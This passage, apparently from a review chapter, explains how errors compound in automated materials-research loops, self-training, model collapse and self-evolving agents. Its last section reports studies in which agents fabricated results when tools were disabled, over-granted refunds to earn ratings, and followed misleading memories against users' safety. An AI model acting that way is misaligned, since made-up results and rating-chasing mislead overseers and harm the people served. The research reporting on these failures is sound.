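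Searching more candidates makes the apparent winner look better even if no candidate is any better. Suppose, for example, that ten polymers all soften at 150 °C and a predictor's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 20 °C. Smith and Winkler calculated that the highest of ten such estimates exceeds the truth by 1.54 standard deviations on average, which here is 31 °C. The loop would predict about 181 °C for the polymer it chose and measure 150 °C. The average excess is 0.85 standard deviations (17 °C) with three polymers and about 3.2 (65 °C) with 1,000.

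Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the short proof. Let Vᵢ be the estimate for option i and μᵢ its true value. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the overestimate of the chosen option averages zero or more.

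Real differences between options weaken the effect. When three options lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. The original 2006 paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of a fault in its simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure. An extractor that read only the 2006 version would store the wrong number even if it copied the text accurately.

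The effect of a shared error depends on which candidates share it. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, their order stays the same and the loop still picks the right candidate, but if only one family of materials is overestimated, that whole family moves up the list.

Extraction mistakes are usually far larger than ordinary noise, so they affect the top of a ranking more. Suppose the softening temperatures of 1,000 polymers average 100 °C with a standard deviation of 50 °C, and the extractor stores kelvins as degrees Celsius for ten of them. The highest of the 990 correct records will be near 262 °C. The ten wrong ones will average 373 °C, and even the lowest of them will usually be above 290 °C. An error rate of 1% can therefore fill nearly the whole top ten with mistakes. An error that makes a good polymer's value too low moves it down the list, where the search is unlikely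 to reach it, so the loop has little chance of discovering the error.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. For the polymers above, with a predictor error of 20 °C, the standard formula keeps 50²/(50² + 20²) = 86% of each estimate's distance from the average. An estimate of 180 °C becomes 169 °C, which is a sensible correction for random noise. A mistaken estimate of 373 °C becomes 335 °C and stays at the top, because the formula assumes errors of about 20 °C. Ben-Haim makes the related objection that somebody has to supply those assumptions.

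Structures with errors have ranked among the top candidates in published searches. Metal–organic frameworks are porous crystals, built from metal atoms and organic links, that chemists screen by computer for uses such as capturing carbon dioxide. Chung and Lah (2026), in *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry*, report that 52% of the top candidates from eight screening studies were found to be chemically invalid when re-examined. Some, for example, lacked hydrogen atoms, which implies an impossible charge on the metal.

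That 52% is weak evidence that the searches favoured the mistakes, because invalid structures were common to begin with. *Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (2024) checked 14 databases with more than 1.9 million structures and found error rates above 40% in most of them. The eight searches may have mostly reproduced existing errors. Less visibly, the errors leave real crystals unscreened when damaged structures stand in for them, according to *Identification of Metal–Organic Frameworks for near Practical Energy Limit CO2 Capture*, which estimates that 46% of the structures in one widely used database have severe errors.

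### When the test records are wrong too

A loop's developers would normally check for such damage by testing the predictor on records it has not seen. If those records come from the same uncleaned database, the test is also unreliable. In the benchmark of Manoj and colleagues, with 15% of records wrong, the plain predictor had a true average error of 0.175 decades and the one trained on cleaned data had 0.136. Against uncleaned test records, their errors appeared to be 0.319 and 0.269.

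Both models look nearly twice as bad as they are, and the apparent benefit of cleaning shrinks from 22% to 16%. The cleaned model still scores better on average, but the scores varied three to five times as much from one simulated database to the next. A real project has only one database, so a single test could easily miss the improvement or make the worse model look better.

A systematic error can distort the test more seriously. If the extractor stores kelvin values as degrees Celsius for one family of polymers, the mistake appears in both the training and the test records. A predictor that learns the inflated values will score well on that family, while a correct predictor will appear to be off by 273 °C. A loop that keeps whichever model scores better would then keep the wrong one. The benchmark provides little evidence about this case, because most of its errors affect records independently.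 Checking the test records by hand against their sources would expose the problem.

### One wrong value over two cycles

Whether a wrong value fades or persists depends on what the loop does with the candidates it selects. For example, suppose polymer A softens at 100 °C, its paper reports 373 K, and the extractor stores 373 °C. Polymers B, C and D are untested relatives of A, each with a true softening point of 110 °C. A rival polymer from another family has an estimated softening point of 180 ± 20 °C, which is about right.

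The predictor is a Gaussian process, which *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes as the most common model for this kind of search. It starts from a baseline, here 100 ± 50 °C, and adjusts each candidate's estimate using the known values of similar candidates. In this example, the members of A's family have a similarity (correlation) of 0.8 with one another, and measurement noise is negligible. The loop ranks candidates by the upper confidence bound with κ = 1, so the rival scores 180 + 20 = 200.

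In the first cycle, the estimate for B is 100 + 0.8 × (373 − 100) = 318 °C, with an uncertainty of 30 °C. B scores 348 and wins easily. What happens next depends on where B's value comes from:

| | The laboratory measures B | The predictor alone scores B |
|---|---|---|
| Value stored for B | 110 °C | 318 °C, a pseudo-label |
| Estimate for C in the second cycle | 226 ± 27 °C | 318 ± 27 °C |
| Score of C | 253 | 345 |
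| Score of the rival | 200 | 200 |
| Next choice | C | C |

Even with measurements, the loop makes the wrong choice in the second cycle, because B's true value only partly offsets A's false one. It picks C and measures it, but polymer D then scores 216, so the loop picks that too. The next relative's score falls to 196, below the rival's, only after three wasted experiments.

The measurements correct the estimates for A's relatives but not the record for A, which the loop is unlikely to test because A already has a value. That record can still do harm under expected improvement, another common ranking rule, which scores a candidate by how far it is likely to exceed the best value so far. If the true best is 170 °C, the rival's expected improvement is about 14 °C. With the false 373 °C as the best, the expected improvement is practically zero for the rival and nearly every other good candidate.

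Without measurements, the estimate for C doesn't change, because B's stored value is exactly what the model had already predicted. The uncertainty still falls from 30 to 27 °C, as it does after a real measurement, because a Gaussian process with fixed settings bases its uncertainty on which candidates have values, not on what those values are. The database now holds two records that make the family look exceptional, and both come from one mistake. The loop will keep choosing A's relatives and never reach the rival.

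A late measurement may not fix this. If a laboratory tests C and gets 110 °C, the result lies almost eight standard deviations below the prediction, so a program that discards outliers might discard the one correct value. In *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) prove that one sufficiently large wrong value can push an ordinary Gaussian process arbitrarily far from the truth. They design a version that gives less weight to values far from a reference prediction. If that reference adapts to the data, wrong values can shift it until correct ones look like outliers, so their simplest method keeps the reference fixed.

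That method's guarantee holds for wrong values of any size, as long as their number grows no faster than the fourth root of the number of experiments. Ignoring constants, this allows about ten wrong values in 10,000 experiments, far fewer than extraction from papers produces.

Chung and Lah describe a longer path, also unmeasured, by which errors can spread in research on porous crystals. Faulty experimental structures supply faulty building blocks, which programs use to assemble large databases of hypothetical crystals. Generative models trained on those databases can produce new structures with the same faults, which may enter the next round of training data. Chung and Lah expect this cycle to amplify the errors, but they do not measure how quickly.

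## When retraining on the system's own output helps and when it makes errors grow

The cycle that Chung and Lah describe needs a model that trains on the output of earlier models, and researchers in information extraction were building such systems by the late 1990s. In *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, Riloff and Jones (1999) gave their program a few seed words and a collection of unannotated texts. The program looked for phrases that often surround the seed words, used those phrases to find new words, and repeated both steps with the longer list. This technique, called bootstrapping, saves people most of the work of labelling examples, but every word the program accepts influences what it accepts next.

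### Semantic drift

Suppose a bootstrapping program collects women's first names. Iris and Rose are correct entries, but they are also flowers, so the phrases around them bring in other flowers, and those bring in more. McIntosh and Curran (2009) use this example in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* to explain semantic drift, in which a list gradually moves away from the category it started with. An ambiguous entry can start the drift even when it is correct.

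One study measured drift using phrases from 16 million biomedical abstracts. Two programs each built lists for ten categories, such as drugs, tumours and cell lines, starting from five seed words per category and adding five words per round for 200 rounds. Two experts judged samples from the lists. For the better program, 90.3% of the first 200 words were correct, compared with 82.3% of words 401 to 600 and 62.0% of words 801 to 1,000. The weaker program's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 58.3%. Part of the decline would probably have happened without drift, because a program tends to find the easy words first.

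The choice of seeds affected precision even when all of them were correct. When McIntosh and Curran started the weaker program from ten random sets of correct seeds, its precision over the first 100 words ranged from 58.3% to 78.8%.

That variation suggested the remedy of running the better program from 50 sets of seeds and combining the resulting lists by vote. Voting raised precision on the first 200 words from 90.3% to 95.1%, but on words 801 to 1,000 only from 62.0% to 65.0%. A likely reason is that voting removes mistakes peculiar to one set of seeds, while an ambiguous word can cause errors in all 50 runs.

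*Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, by Murphy and Curran, describes another remedy: growing several categories at once and using each to limit the others. If the program is building a list of flowers alongside the list of names, it can set aside any word that qualifies for both. McIntosh and Curran also tested a filter that compares each new word with the earliest and latest entries. A word that resembles only the latest entries probably results from drift. On long lists, the filter improved precision by more than 10%.

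### The Never-Ending Language Learner

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, came closer to a research loop, though it did no experiments. It ran day and night, and in every cycle it extracted facts from the web and retrained its extractors on those facts. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days.

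The team supplied 123 categories, such as cities and athletes, and 55 relations, such as a company having offices in a place, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components then proposed new entries:

- One learned phrases such as "mayor of X" from two billion sentences.
- One read lists and tables on web pages.
- One judged words by their form, for instance their endings and capital letters.
- One inferred new relations from stored ones with rules it had learned.

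Another program accepted an entry if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. It also enforced constraints, so something already stored as a city could not also be stored as an athlete. In this version, NELL never removed an entry after accepting it.

If c different phrases had extracted an entry, the phrase component gave it a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ. Four phrases give 0.94, which is enough for acceptance without support from any other component. The formula treats the phrases as independent evidence, although several of them may trace back to one mistaken entry.

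Carlson and colleagues estimated precision by judging 100 random entries from each third of the run. The last column multiplies out their figures.

| Cycles | Entries accepted | Estimated precision | Wrong entries, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

With samples of 100, each estimate could be off by up to ten points, but the decline is much larger. Carlson and colleagues attribute it partly to NELL extracting the easy facts first and partly to mistakes that taught NELL to make more mistakes.

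The decline was uneven. In a closer check of 14 categories and relations, record labels stayed at 100% throughout, while card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero. Spam from gambling sites had filled the card games category with strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". NELL added 2,472 entries to it in the last third of the run, more than twice as many as in the first two thirds combined.

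NELL accepted "persistent cookies" as a baked good because two components that were supposed to make independent errors had both learned from the same stored word. That word was "cookies", which NELL had correctly stored as a baked good. From web pages about browsers, NELL then learned to associate the phrase "X are enabled in" with baked goods, and the phrase brought in "persistent cookies". The component that judges word forms had learned that the names of baked goods often end in "cookies", so it also classified "persistent cookies" as a baked good.

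### What the human corrections did

People did little in NELL's first 67 days. Every ten cycles, someone spent a few minutes reviewing the proposed inference rules and approved 92% of them. Later in 2010, the team also began correcting entries. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a profile of the project, reports that after "internet cookies" set off a chain of errors among the entries for baked goods, the researchers spent a few minutes every two weeks looking for mistakes.

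In *Never-Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015) took NELL's stored entries from ten points in its history, retrained the extractors on each version, and ran them all on the same web text. They then judged the ten most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations. The version from cycle 166 did well, those from cycles 261 to 731 did worse, and the one from cycle 886 did best, with a precision of 0.85. Cycles 100 to 166 had received 31% of all the human feedback in NELL's history, and Mitchell and colleagues think this burst temporarily raised its accuracy.

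This is reasonable evidence that corrections helped and that the benefit faded, but nobody ran a second NELL without corrections for comparison. The team also added new components over the same years, which may explain much of the later improvement. The 0.85 figure covers only the most confident predictions, so it can't be compared directly with the 57% from 2010.

The corrections were few compared with the errors. People flagged 85,088 wrong entries in 58 months, or 1,467 a month. At that pace they would have flagged about 3,200 during the 67-day run, in which NELL accepted about 64,000 wrong entries. But correcting the source of an error can prevent more errors. Rejecting the phrase "are enabled in" takes a few seconds and blocks every entry the phrase would have wrongly added as a baked good, which is why Carlson and colleagues proposed asking people about phrases as well as entries.

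Some of NELL's errors lasted for years. It came to treat phrases ending in "layer" as sports team positions, so it stored "cloud layer" alongside "quarterback", and nothing else in its data contradicted this. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from such cases that a system that learns alone can check whether its entries are consistent with one another, but consistent entries can still be wrong.

### A simple model of growing bias

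A small calculation shows why some loops settle down while others run away. It is an illustration, not a fit to any real system. Let b be the bias in the predictor's estimates, for example how many degrees too high it places the softening points of one polymer family. Each cycle adds new bias c, from fresh extraction mistakes. A share α of the training data comes from outside and is unbiased, and the rest is the loop's own output. Selecting confident or extreme outputs multiplies the bias in that output by g. Then

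b(next) = g(1 − α)b + c.

If g(1 − α) is below 1, the bias settles at c / (1 − g(1 − α)). Otherwise it grows without limit. In the table, the bias starts at zero and each cycle adds 1 °C.

| g | α | g(1 − α) | After 5 cycles | After 10 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 3.4 °C | 4.5 °C | 5.0 °C | 5 °C |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 4.2 °C | 6.8 °C | 11.0 °C | 11.1 °C |
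| 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 5.4 °C | 12.0 °C | 153 °C | No limit |

After five cycles the three loops differ by only 2 °C, so a short trial would reveal little about which will fail. The threshold for the share of outside data is α = 1 − 1/g, which is 23% when g is 1.3. A loop with 20% outside data is just below it.

If the extractor makes no new errors (c = 0), an existing bias halves about every three cycles in the first loop and about every seven in the second, but it doubles about every 18 cycles in the third.

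Turning uncertain predictions into firm labels can be enough to push g above 1. Suppose 100 polymers look identical to a predictor, which gives each a 70% chance of dissolving in water, when in fact 60 of them do. If the loop labels each polymer with the likelier answer, all 100 become "soluble". The next predictor learns a rate of 100%, so the bias grows from 10 percentage points to 40. If the loop had instead drawn each label at random, with a 70% chance of "soluble", the bias would have stayed at about 10 points.

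Researchers call this self-reinforcement confirmation bias. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of programs that locate objects in images, describes the same sequence, in which noisy pseudo-labels distort what the model learns and the distorted model then produces noisier pseudo-labels. Keeping only confident predictions helps if those predictions are also more likely to be accurate. In the polymer example, the Gaussian process became more certain after the loop stored its own wrong estimate, so a confidence filter would have let the error through.

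### Why the first few rounds can help

The recursion describes only bias, but people retrain models on their own predictions mainly because doing so can remove random error. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) work out both effects exactly for linear regression in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*.

In this analysis, a quantity is assumed to depend linearly on p features, and the first model is fitted to n noisy measurements of it, with p larger than n. In every later round, the procedure draws n new inputs, labels them with the current model, and fits a new model to those pseudo-labels alone. Because there are fewer examples than features, many models match the labels perfectly, and the procedure takes the one with the smallest coefficients. In effect, the new model keeps the part of the old one that the new inputs cover and discards the rest.

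Random error points in no particular direction, so with p = 2n each round throws away about half of it. The true signal survives better if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, since nearly every sample will cover that direction. Wu and colleagues write s for the variance along it, relative to the other directions, and τ for p/n − 1. Each fit, including the first, keeps a share s/(s + τ) of the signal. After round t the error from lost signal, as a fraction of the signal's own variance, is

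(1 − (s/(s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹)².

Each round divides the random error by 1 + τ, apart from a small amount that each new sample adds. The results below apply the formulas to s = 25 and p = 2n, with noise as large as the signal. A total error of 100% is as bad as predicting the average for every case.

| Round | Lost signal | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (measurements only) | 0.1% | 100.1% | 100% |
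| 3 | 2.1% | 12.7% | 15% |
| 6 | 5.8% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 20 | 31.5% | 0.1% | 32% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The best round to stop at is round 6. With a tenth of the noise it would be round 3, and with a hundredth it would be round 1, which is barely better than not retraining. A loop that starts from accurate labels therefore has little to gain. If no direction stands out (s = 1), the total error only rises or only falls. If p is no larger than n, each new model reproduces the old one.

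In a real project, the noise level and the true signal are unknown. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the error at each round by adapting generalised cross-validation, a standard way to estimate a model's error on new cases from its training data. They prove that the estimate becomes accurate across the whole sequence of rounds as the data grow, so the loop can choose when to stop without extra labels.

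The proof assumes that the errors in the original measurements are random, independent and zero on average, and that each round draws fresh inputs without selecting among them. The kelvin mistake breaks the first assumption. If the features identify the affected polymer family, the first model learns to add 273 degrees to its predictions for that family, and later rounds preserve the error. The stopping rule would not detect this, because its labels contain the same mistake.

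### How long to train between rounds

*Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Sanders, Henter and colleagues, 2026) tested both the number of training rounds and how intensively the model trains in each one. The team wanted a synthetic voice that can stress a chosen word or express a chosen emotion. This requires recordings labelled for stress or emotion, which are expensive because people have to listen to and judge them. The team kept the human labels for between 0.5% and 20% of the recordings and hid the other labels. A model trained on the labelled recordings guessed the missing labels by checking which label best reproduced each recording. It then repeatedly trained further on all the recordings and guessed the labels again.

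When the model made 50 passes over the data between relabelling rounds, the labels got worse. For word stress with 1% human labels, the F1 score fell from about 0.45 to about 0.24. For emotion, it fell well below the starting model's score at every share of human labels. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise individual wrong labels later, and 50 passes give them time to do both. The next round of labels then repeats the memorised errors.

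The loop was much more stable with 10 passes between rounds, and its scores often improved. The score for emotion labels rose from about 0.33 to 0.40 with 1% human labels, and from about 0.35 to over 0.45 with 5%, mostly in the first round. With 0.5%, which for emotion meant 50 recordings, the score stayed flat, probably because the starting model was too weak to improve by training on its own output. Retraining didn't help with 20% either.

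Better labels generally produced better speech. Thirty listeners compared voices trained on the improved labels with voices trained on labels guessed in a single round. They preferred the improved voices about 68% of the time for word stress with 1% human labels, and 63% of the time for emotion with 5%. Emotion with 1% was a tie. An automatic emotion classifier scored the voice with 5% human labels above one trained on all the human labels, but the listeners preferred the fully labelled voice.

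At 1% human labels, α in the simple recursion is only about 0.01, which is far too small to hold back a steady bias. The gains must come mainly from removing random errors, as in the regression model. They also depended on a separate set of recordings with human labels, which Sanders and colleagues used to score each round. They then trained a fresh model on the labels from the best-scoring round. Without such recordings, a loop could have continued past the peak with no sign that it had done so.

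### AlphaFold's use of its own predictions

The best-known scientific success of this kind is AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. They first trained a network on experimentally determined structures, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and kept the confident predictions. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on a mixture of about three quarters predictions and one quarter experimental structures. The second network was considerably more accurate than one trained on experimental structures alone.

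Several features of the design limited the spread of errors. It used only one round of pseudo-labels, so errors couldn't compound over many cycles. Experimental structures made up a quarter of the examples, and at that share, under the simple recursion, bias would grow without limit only if g exceeded 1.33, even over many rounds. Training often gave the second network only a piece of the protein or fewer related sequences, so it couldn't easily copy the first network's answer and had to learn to reach it from less information. A blind competition on unpublished structures then tested the finished system.

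AlphaFold 3 was trained partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version to correct a flaw. The new design tended to predict neat structure in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, whereas the older version predicted loose strands there. Training on the older predictions taught the new model to do the same. A model trained on another model's output picks up its habits, which was the purpose here, but in a research loop a harmful habit would pass on just as easily.

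### Model collapse

Language and image models raise a related problem, because much of the text and imagery on the web now comes from earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and then, for nine generations, trained a new copy on the previous model's text. By the end, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original articles in the training data.

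Their mathematics covers two simple cases. In one, a model reproduces categories in the same proportions as its training data. If 1% of materials belong to a rare family and each generation trains on 100 examples, there is a 37% chance that the family is missing from the next sample (0.99¹⁰⁰). It can't return after that, because no later model is trained on any examples of it. In the other case, a model fits a bell curve to M examples by maximum likelihood. The fitted variance is on average only (M − 1)/M of the true one, so with 100 examples it shrinks by 1% per generation and by 63% over 100 generations. The output becomes steadily more uniform, and the first values to disappear are the extremes, which are often the target of a materials search.

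Both cases assume that each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, and most replies to the paper change that assumption.

### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) add each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data. They prove that for linear models, the error then stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

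A simpler example has the same mathematics. Suppose a laboratory estimates the average softening point of a polymer family from 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 20 °C, so the average is typically off by 20/√100 = 2 °C. In each later round a program invents 100 values around the current average, with the same spread, and recomputes the average. If the new values replace the old ones, every round adds an independent error of 2 °C, and after 100 rounds the typical error is 2 × √100 = 20 °C. If the program keeps all the values, the batch in round k makes up only 1/k of the data and shifts the average by only 2/k °C. The squared errors then add up to

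2² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 2² × π²/6,

and the typical error never exceeds 2.6 °C. Retraining still does slight harm, but the harm stops growing.

The program in this example invents values without any systematic error. If each batch instead carried a new bias of 1 °C on top of the current average, keeping the old data would slow the growth of the error but not stop it, because the sum of the shifts, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no limit.

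Experiments with larger models have had more mixed results. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) describe several in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* In one, performance kept declining as a team added synthetic data to a fixed original set. In another, a large enough share of original data prevented collapse. In a third, a language model that received new real text in every round stayed coherent, but its output became less varied.

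### Checking the outputs before training

Another reply is to filter the generated data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues (2025) that found a sufficiently effective verifier can limit collapse. How much a filter helps depends on how differently it treats right and wrong outputs. Suppose 20% of a loop's new records are wrong, and a checker passes 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the records that get through,

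(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 7%

are wrong. If the checker shares the extractor's misunderstanding and also passes 95% of the wrong records, the share stays at 20%. The loop has then added a step and gained nothing, except perhaps unwarranted trust in its data.

Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improving systems also finds that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it can't. They rank the types of check from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and report that systems with higher-ranked checks have demonstrated stronger improvement. Materials data fall in between, because range checks catch only some of the errors.

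### A guarantee for mixed data, and its price

Wang and colleagues themselves prove a more general result. In their setting, every cycle adds a batch of new real data and a batch of output from the current model, keeps everything from earlier cycles, and trains on the whole collection. Real data make up a share α of each addition, and nobody has to know which items are real. The learning method must be sound, in the sense that on n clean examples its distance from the truth shrinks at least as fast as n⁻ᵖ for some p above zero, whatever the truth happens to be within a broad class. The measure of distance must also be convex, which most common ones are. After t cycles the model's distance from the truth is then at most a constant times

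t^(−min(p, α)),

with an extra logarithm if p and α are equal.

The exponent α is the share of each new batch that is correct. The batch in cycle t makes up about 1/t of the stored data, so that cycle removes about α/t of the remaining contamination. Over many cycles, these reductions compound, and contamination falls in proportion to t⁻ᵅ.

Under the guarantee, the model eventually reaches the truth however small the share of real data is, but this can take a very long time. If p = 0.5, a common rate for simple statistical estimates, a thousand cycles on clean data reduce the upper bound on the error by a factor of 32. With 10% real data, they only halve it. The actual error may fall faster than these bounds. Wang and colleagues report that their experiments with image generators and language models agreed with the theory, including the change in behaviour where α passes p.

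### Where the results part ways

Most of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what the loop trains on.

| Work | Training data in each round | Outside data after the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Latest output only | None | Collapse |
| Wu and colleagues | New inputs with the latest model's labels | None | Error falls, then rises |
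| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All output so far plus the original data | None | Error stays bounded |
| Wang and colleagues | All output so far plus all real data | A fixed share every round | Error goes to zero, slowly if the share is small |
| Sanders and colleagues | Human labels plus fresh guesses for the rest | Human labels for choosing the best round | Gain with short training, loss with long |
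| AlphaFold 2 | Experimental structures plus confident predictions, one round | A blind test at the end | Gain |

The theoretical results in the table assume that the model's output enters the training data without selection, but research loops usually pick the most promising or most confident cases. Selection raises g above 1 in the simple recursion, and the proofs don't cover those values. AlphaFold improved after training on its own confident predictions, so selection isn't always harmful, but that was a single round.

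The other shared assumption is that the outside data are unbiased. Wang and colleagues also consider real data with a fixed bias, and the loop then converges just as reliably, but to the biased answer. The recursion gives the same result. If the outside data have a bias β, g = 1 and there are no other new errors, the loop's bias settles at exactly β, whatever the value of α. A larger share of outside data only makes it settle sooner. Recovery is possible if the bias in the newly arriving data shrinks from cycle to cycle, for example because someone corrects how the data are collected.

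A loop that reads the literature can get outside data from newly published papers, but the extractor adds its systematic errors to the values before they reach the predictor. The loop can therefore keep its share of "real" data high in every cycle and still settle on the wrong value.

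## How errors persist in an agent's memory, code and tool library

The loops in the previous section changed by retraining a model, but an agent can also change while its language model stays the same. It can save notes on what it has learned, keep past solutions as examples, write new tools, or edit its workflow, the sequence of steps and prompts it follows for each task. A laboratory that rents its language model from a company may have no other way to improve the agent.

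Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent as four parts, θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow). After each task, an update rule f combines the current parts with τ, the log of what the agent did, and r, the feedback it received:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

The feedback can be a user's rating, a test result or the agent's own assessment of its work. If the feedback is wrong, or the agent misjudges what led to it, the mistake enters θ′ and can affect every later task.

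### One mistake in four forms

Suppose a paper lists softening temperatures in a column with no unit, and the agent in the polymer loop reads 373 K as 373 °C. Besides recording the wrong temperature, the agent may store the misreading in any of four ways.

| Where | What the agent stores | When the mistake returns | What builds on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | "This journal gives softening temperatures in °C" | The agent opens another paper from the journal | New notes that treat the rule as known |
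| Past solutions | All the steps that led to 373 °C | A new paper looks similar | More solutions copied from the first |
| Tools | A function that labels the column °C | Any later step calls the function | Other functions that use its output |
| Workflow | A step that rejects values far below those already stored | Every paper | A dataset without the correct, lower values |

A bad training record is easier to find than an error in an agent's memory, code or tool library, because a person can compare the record with the paper it came from. A note in memory about a journal, for example, may be true of some papers and false of others, so a person can't check it against a single page. The note also has no effect until the agent retrieves it, so the errors it causes can look unrelated.

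The damage is also harder to undo, because deleting a faulty tool leaves the records it wrote in place. Finding those records requires provenance data that links each one to the version of the tool that produced it.

### Lessons from a single event

NELL's accuracy declined over many cycles, but a stored memory can change an agent's behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It inferred from that episode that refunds earn good ratings, and it applied this rule where a refund made no sense.

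That result came from one simulated history, so the team also wrote 40 sets of misleading memories about sales, service, medicine and finance. Each set listed past actions with their ratings and ended with a new query. In one set, a user had been shot, and earlier advice to go to an emergency room had low ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance, reasoning that the low ratings probably came from people who had no emergency.

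Without the memories, none of the seven models gave a bad answer. With them, an average of 71.8% of answers served the past ratings at the expense of the user or the business. The team designed the cases to mislead, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary memories do harm. Telling the agents that memories were "for reference only" and that they had to decide for themselves reduced the average to 51.4%. In a separate test on 50 programming tasks, memory raised the success rate from 46% to 60%, and the rate stayed at 60% when a similar instruction was added.

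Another of the team's tests is closer to a research loop. The team wrote 30 tasks that each required a tool and then disabled the tools, so the only correct response was to report that the task had failed. They compared agents without memory to agents that could draw on about 1,300 stored examples, each with a question and a plan written by GPT-4.1.

| Model | Made up a result, no memory | Made up a result, with memory |
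|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 73.3% (22 of 30) |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 70.0% (21 of 30) |

Each difference is only three cases. Even if memory changed the outcome in only those three, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The agreement between the two models is a little more evidence, but both attempted the same 30 tasks. Nothing suggests that the stored plans were wrong. Plans written for working tools may lead an agent to expect a result at every step, but the test did not examine why the rates rose.

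The test gives much firmer evidence that both 2025 models made up results in most cases even without memory. If a research loop stored such a result as a measurement, nothing in the record would show later cycles that it was made up.

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from a real failure. Many agents write a short reflection after a failed experiment and use it to plan the next one. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, point out that the same flat learning curve can come from a bad hypothesis, a poor experimental design or a bug in the code. In a single reflection, an agent tends to blame the cause that is most visible and easiest to edit. If it stores "this method doesn't work" when the code was at fault, it may never try the method again.

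SAGE has a language model propose three to five explanations, each with evidence from the run. A separate critic scores them, and a fixed rule determines from the top-scoring explanation whether to change the method, the design or the hypothesis. SAGE obtained usable measurements for 11 of 12 research topics, compared with five for the same pipeline with a single reflection.

That comparison doesn't show that SAGE's diagnoses were correct. SAGE sends runs that produce no measurement to a separate repair procedure before it evaluates any explanations, and that procedure may account for much of the gain.

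### Self-made tools and inherited code

An agent usually tests a new tool on the task it wrote the tool for. Shao and colleagues examined what happens when the next task differs slightly. They used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. The second was similar, but doing it carelessly does damage. For example, the archive might contain file names that point outside the folder, so unpacking it could overwrite system files.

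Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5% of the tasks the tool was faulty, and in the other 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Another language model made these judgements, and people who reviewed its verdicts for two of the eight models largely agreed. All the faults were security weaknesses, so the rate for scientific mistakes could be quite different.

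A tool that works for one task can also fail when an agent reuses it for another. In a case the team chose for illustration, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. A function that reads elastic constants could fail the same way if the next paper used the other convention for shear.

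When an agent edits the same code repeatedly, each version inherits the faults of the last. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of such work at Amazon, with more than 220 experiments. The team used AutoResearch, a method published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a language model edits a training script, runs it, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Each new edit starts from the best script so far.

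The team applied the method to two systems in a book recommendation service. In the slower one, the agent rewrote the whole script for each experiment, and an experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. In the faster one, the agent changed only settings and the model's architecture, and an experiment took 6 to 52 minutes.

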